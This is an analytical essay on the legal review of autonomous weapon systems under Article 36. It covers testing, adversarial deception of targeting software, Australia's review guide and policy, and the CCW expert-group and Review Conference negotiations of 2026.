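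A weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very accurately in trials although nobody can explain how. Buchan warns that this may be "more luck than judgement". Enough independent trials can rule out chance, but the software may still be relying on a clue that happened to be present in the trials. If every combatant in the trials stood beside a military vehicle, the software might have learned to look for the vehicle. It would then be unreliable wherever civilians and military vehicles share a road. An explanation is therefore most valuable when the state wants to use the weapon in conditions it has not tested.

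Developers may also have trained the system on incomplete, synthetic or biased data, making it behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Buchan suggests that a reviewer could restrict such a system to stable and predictable environments. This addresses both problems well if commanders can tell when conditions have changed, which is easier on the open sea than in a town that people are fleeing and returning to.

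Keeping a weapon in familiar surroundings does not solve the problem of emergent behaviour, which a system acquires by continuing to learn. Once the weapon has changed in this way, its successful trials apply only to an earlier version. The state has to control the learning itself or give a person direct control of the weapon.

Deliberate interference is the hardest problem. The 3/*n* calculation relies on the weapon meeting much the same mix of situations in service as in its trials, but an enemy will look for the few situations in which it fails. Buchan describes someone altering the appearance of a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. In the scenario that McKee and Colclough describe for the Lieber Institute, tyres on tanks cause the weapon to miss a real target. The force then loses an opportunity to attack, which is less serious than an attack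 on the disguised bus that could kill children. Hackers might also reprogram a weapon to attack civilians.

Testers can prepare for some of this. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for realistic testing to show that weapons work against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. It also requires a system to stop the engagement or seek further operator input if it cannot stay within its time and area limits. Copeland's varied tactical situations could include tests against adaptive adversaries. But testers can try only the countermeasures they think of, and an enemy may use others.

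Buchan also suggests allowing only defensive use and requiring direct human control at all times. Defensive use helps greatly if the weapon shoots down incoming rockets, because a rocket is hard to mistake for a civilian. It helps much less with the machine gun that defends itself, which may encounter a lost civilian. A limit on the kinds of target would be more useful to a reviewer than a limit to defensive use. Human control helps if the operator has information that the software lacks. For example, most people would recognise a painted school bus in a clear picture, but not if the screen showed only a symbol marked "military transport".

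Buchan requires the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may impose strict conditions or, if those are impossible or inadequate, conclude that the state cannot use the weapon lawfully. This usefully adds to Copeland's list, which does not cover what should happen when the evidence is missing. The requirement would be too strict if it meant fully explaining every decision, since nobody can fully explain how a human gunner recognises a tank either. Good results could reasonably make up for a partial explanation if the weapon stays within well-tested conditions, does not learn in service and is hard to deceive.

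### Certification

Copeland describes certification as part of the legal review, and his eight elements do not include a separate certificate. The 2021 post in Articles of War describes the review itself as certifying that a state can field an AWS consistently with IHL. Copeland's book places certification for particular environments and operations in the review's governance stage.

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* proposes replacing the call for meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons. Copeland's functional step does not require choosing between the two, because the reviewer both examines the system and determines how much control people must keep.

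The same article describes how a US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps and a flawed review process. Human control of the attack did not prevent the mistake. Certifying the satellite-guided bomb would not have prevented it either, unless the certifiers had also examined how the force chose and checked its coordinates.

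## What states have adopted, and what reviews can settle

By March 2024 the Australian Defence Force had added Copeland's functional step to the internal guide its lawyers follow when they review weapons. As Copeland described it in Articles of War, the guide has three parts. Part I defines terms, outlines the process and lists individual responsibilities. Part II covers the traditional steps and Australia's obligations under international law. Part III adds the functional step for new and emerging technology, including AWS. Copeland directed the office responsible for these reviews at the time, so the guide is weaker evidence of acceptance than adoption by another state would be.

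The force planned to trial the step over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial was due to end by March 2026. To be useful, the trial had to test whether lawyers can work through eight elements, but also two harder questions: whether engineers can supply the performance data in time, and whether two reviewers with the same data would reach the same finding.

### Australia's policy on military AI

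The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) covers AI in warfighting and support work. Staff who study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity". That advice determines whether the system needs an Article 36 review and, if so, at which stages of its life. This fits Copeland's view that lawyers should be involved from the design stage and remain involved after purchase. The policy does not mention a functional step, but it doesn't prescribe any other review method either, so the omission is weak evidence about the trial.

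The policy is looser than the treaty in one sentence, which describes the purpose of a review as ensuring that a weapon's use "in some, or all circumstances, is lawful". Article 36 requires states to determine when the law would *prohibit* the use. A drone that identifies vehicles well in clear air and badly in smoke is lawful in some circumstances, and a reviewer who established only that would never restrict its use in smoke. The policy's wording is probably careless drafting, and Australia is bound by the treaty's wording in any case.

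Several of Copeland's eight elements appear in the policy as management duties outside the legal review. At each stage of a system's life, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for it. Before handing the system to the next officer, that official must document and accept its risks and limitations. The Accountable Officer also ensures that the system has an appropriate "control model" for how people and the AI interact, with examples ranging from direct human oversight to machines that team with other machines. Copeland would have the legal reviewer determine how much human control the system needs to be lawful. The two arrangements are compatible if the officer treats the reviewer's answer as a minimum. Otherwise, an officer under pressure to save staff could choose a model with less human control than the review assumed.

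The policy does not apply to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, which has its own framework for AI. Article 36 binds Australia no matter which agency builds a weapon, so the directorate's autonomous cyber tools may still need review.

### The expert meetings

Australia has also tried to interest other governments. It held a first expert meeting on the legal review of AWS in Sydney in March 2023. Copeland chaired the second, also in Sydney, on 16–18 April 2024. Experts from inside and outside government came from Australia, Britain, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Renato Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and two colleagues wrote the report of that meeting, and barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), a law blog post, reproduces their summary.

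The government experts spent the first day describing how their states conduct reviews. Participants then discussed fairly basic matters, including definitions of key terms, the difference between reviewing a weapon and reviewing a method, and whether "legal review" means a process or its outcome. They also discussed the security of autonomous weapon systems, the role of industry and how much states should disclose. The meeting contributed to the "Elements of Good Practice", which the organisers handled separately from the report. States are free to ignore the elements because an expert meeting cannot bind governments.

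The Australian government, with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, convened a third meeting in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, government experts again presented their national practices, this time followed by updates on work by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society and academics.

The 2024 report describes the eight participants as a community of "like-minded States", and Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye were not among them. The meetings may well improve reviews in countries that already take reviews seriously, but they are not evidence that the method appeals to other countries.

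### Few reviews, and fewer in public

Many states that are required to conduct legal reviews show no sign of doing so. Copeland wrote in Articles of War that, considering how many states have joined the Protocol, there is limited evidence of reviews even for conventional weapons, and still less for autonomous weapons. Until shortly before his post, no state had publicly disclosed how it reviews autonomous weapons. The Sydney report, as barnoldlaw reproduces it, calls the practice of legal review "far from universal".

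States have good reasons for keeping review results secret. If a review found that a drone could not recognise vehicles through smoke beyond 30 metres, an enemy who read the published result would know to use smoke. But secrecy also protects states that reviewed a weapon superficially or not at all. The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and no outside body checks their finding before troops use the weapon.

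Supporters of reviews reply that shared practice builds confidence. The Sydney report makes this argument, mainly about how reviews are conducted rather than their results. A state can publish its review guide and explain who takes part and what evidence they demand, without revealing what any weapon can do. Other governments can then see whether its reviewers test targeting functions at all, but not whether a particular weapon passed or whether the reviewers followed the guide when the army was in a hurry. Allies that already exchange secrets can also compare test data. Rivals will mostly have to rely on each other's assurances, so shared practice will build the least confidence between them.

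### Existing law or new rules

Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders argue that existing law is suited to regulating autonomous weapon systems if states apply it through legal reviews. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any attack, whatever the weapon. Copeland adds in Articles of War that, without new law, the legal risk comes less from the weapon itself than from how forces use it. A review that tests each targeting function lets states apply the existing rules to that risk before anyone uses the weapon, without waiting for a treaty.

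Like Copeland, Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. But a government that relies on his argument should not only declare this but also be ready to test its weapons function by function and refuse those that fail.

The ICRC repeated its recommendation for new binding rules in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), a position paper on how the present law applies to AWS. In a later paper, the ICRC (2026) explained that forces are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against which targets. It warned that this trend, along with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode the limits IHL already imposes. Its August working paper, ICRC (2026), lists what a treaty should contain, including a ban on AWS that target people.

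A legal review cannot impose that ban, because a reviewer applies existing law, which does not forbid a weapon merely because it selects human targets autonomously. If such a weapon reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians, recognised surrender and passed every other test, a reviewer following Copeland would have to find it lawful for the conditions tested. Better reviews would not change this, so anyone who thinks a machine should never select human targets has to seek a new rule. Copeland can fairly reply that few weapons would pass those tests in a town. That addresses the fear of unlawful killing, but not the moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to target.

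Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, takes much the same position as the ICRC. Its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which Bonnie Docherty delivered in Geneva on 1 September, calls for a ban on systems that target people and for references to human rights law. Austria has argued more directly against leaving the matter to each state. Its delegate warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Article 36 has no remedy for these differences, since two states can test the same drone honestly and accept different error rates.

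States would still need legal reviews even with a treaty. If it barred AWS from operating for more than an hour without a new human decision, Article 36 reviewers would also have to test whether a weapon stops on time, including when it has lost its radio link. The ICRC and Copeland disagree about whether the present rules are enough, but both could use his method to check compliance.

### Who sets the level of human control

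Human control is the most disputed issue in the debate over new rules. Copeland would have the reviewer decide what human control each function needs, whereas a general treaty requirement would apply to every weapon before anyone had tested it.

States have discussed such a requirement in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body that works by consensus under the CCW. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September sets out what paragraph 36 of the Group's draft involved at that point:

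- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal compliance and ethical considerations;
- restrictions on matters such as scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a person can change the system's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system.

Copeland's reviewer might impose any of these as a condition of approval. The approaches differ when the reviewer finds that a weapon can comply with the law without one of them. For example, a missile might be unable to receive an order to abort once an enemy jams its radio. If tests showed that it attacked only warships and the state confined it to an empty stretch of sea, the reviewer could approve it, but a strict duty to retain the ability to deactivate every weapon would rule it out.

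Copeland's approach suits that missile better, but it depends entirely on the quality of the review. A general requirement still protects civilians when a reviewer is careless or has poor data, and other states can more easily tell whether a government has accepted such a requirement. The draft also mentioned ethical considerations, which a legal review does not normally decide. A modest common minimum would keep most of the benefit of both approaches if reviewers added stricter control where a function needed it.

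### The expert group's report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", but the GGE did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. When the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the preparatory meeting, he listed a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. He also listed measures to reduce risk across a weapon's life, which are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Both requirements are close to what Copeland asks a reviewer to establish.

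Word order mattered to some delegations. The December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. By the end, the chair and Türkiye were both using the phrase "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". A state could use this phrase to argue that software may exercise part of the control.

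Whether the requirement adds to existing law is also disputed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, records that the chair had earlier moved human control from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the obligations specific to autonomous weapons, which suggests that the requirement is new. But according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record on the Group's last day its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with IHL but that states should choose its forms and methods. As Türkiye and Russia read it, each state still decides how much control is enough, much as it does under Article 36.

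The wording on legal reviews changed in a similar way. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct them, although Article 36 already requires parties to the Protocol to do so. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, pointed this out and wanted all the draft's protective measures to become legal requirements. By the last day, according to Türkiye's statement, paragraph 37, on legal reviews, used "must". Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, agreed to this on the understanding that each state conducts reviews under its own existing obligations. For states that share this view, "must" adds no duty to review. Türkiye also said that accepting the wording did not mean recognising a rule of customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they had joined.

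The December draft also called for a review of changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This functional test is much like Copeland's and would probably cover the software update that enables a weapon to recognise tanks carrying tyres. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because states could interpret it permissively. That risk is real, since each state would judge significance for itself. But without the word, every minor correction to the targeting software would need legal review, leaving reviewers less time for the dangerous changes. A better draft would keep the word and give examples of changes that always count as significant, such as adding a new class of target.

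The report may also affect what states have to review. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal AWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained on the last day that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A traditional review, by contrast, starts from the use the state intends. A gun that can fire without an operator's confirmation would still meet the characterisation even if its owner meant always to require that confirmation.

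In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could make any component that *might* feed an autonomous weapon part of a weapon system, and so subject to Article 36. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that a weapon can operate without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought the new wording meant the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the software that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. He is unsure whether states intended this wider reach. A reviewer could not sensibly test every possible combination of components, and would do better to approve particular ones and prohibit the rest.

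### The November Review Conference

Treaty supporters were disappointed by the report but wanted to build on it. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported more than 70 supporters.

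The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) describes it in detail, from a pro-treaty standpoint, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Under one heavily qualified sentence, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". This is fairly close to Copeland's view of what the law needs.

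Delegates could not reach consensus even on this. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, they were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

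Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and notes that either can now veto binding rules within the CCW. He concludes that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW would bind only the states that joined it. If it banned AWS that target people, reviewers in those states would have to reject such weapons, but Russia could decline to join and approve them after its own review.
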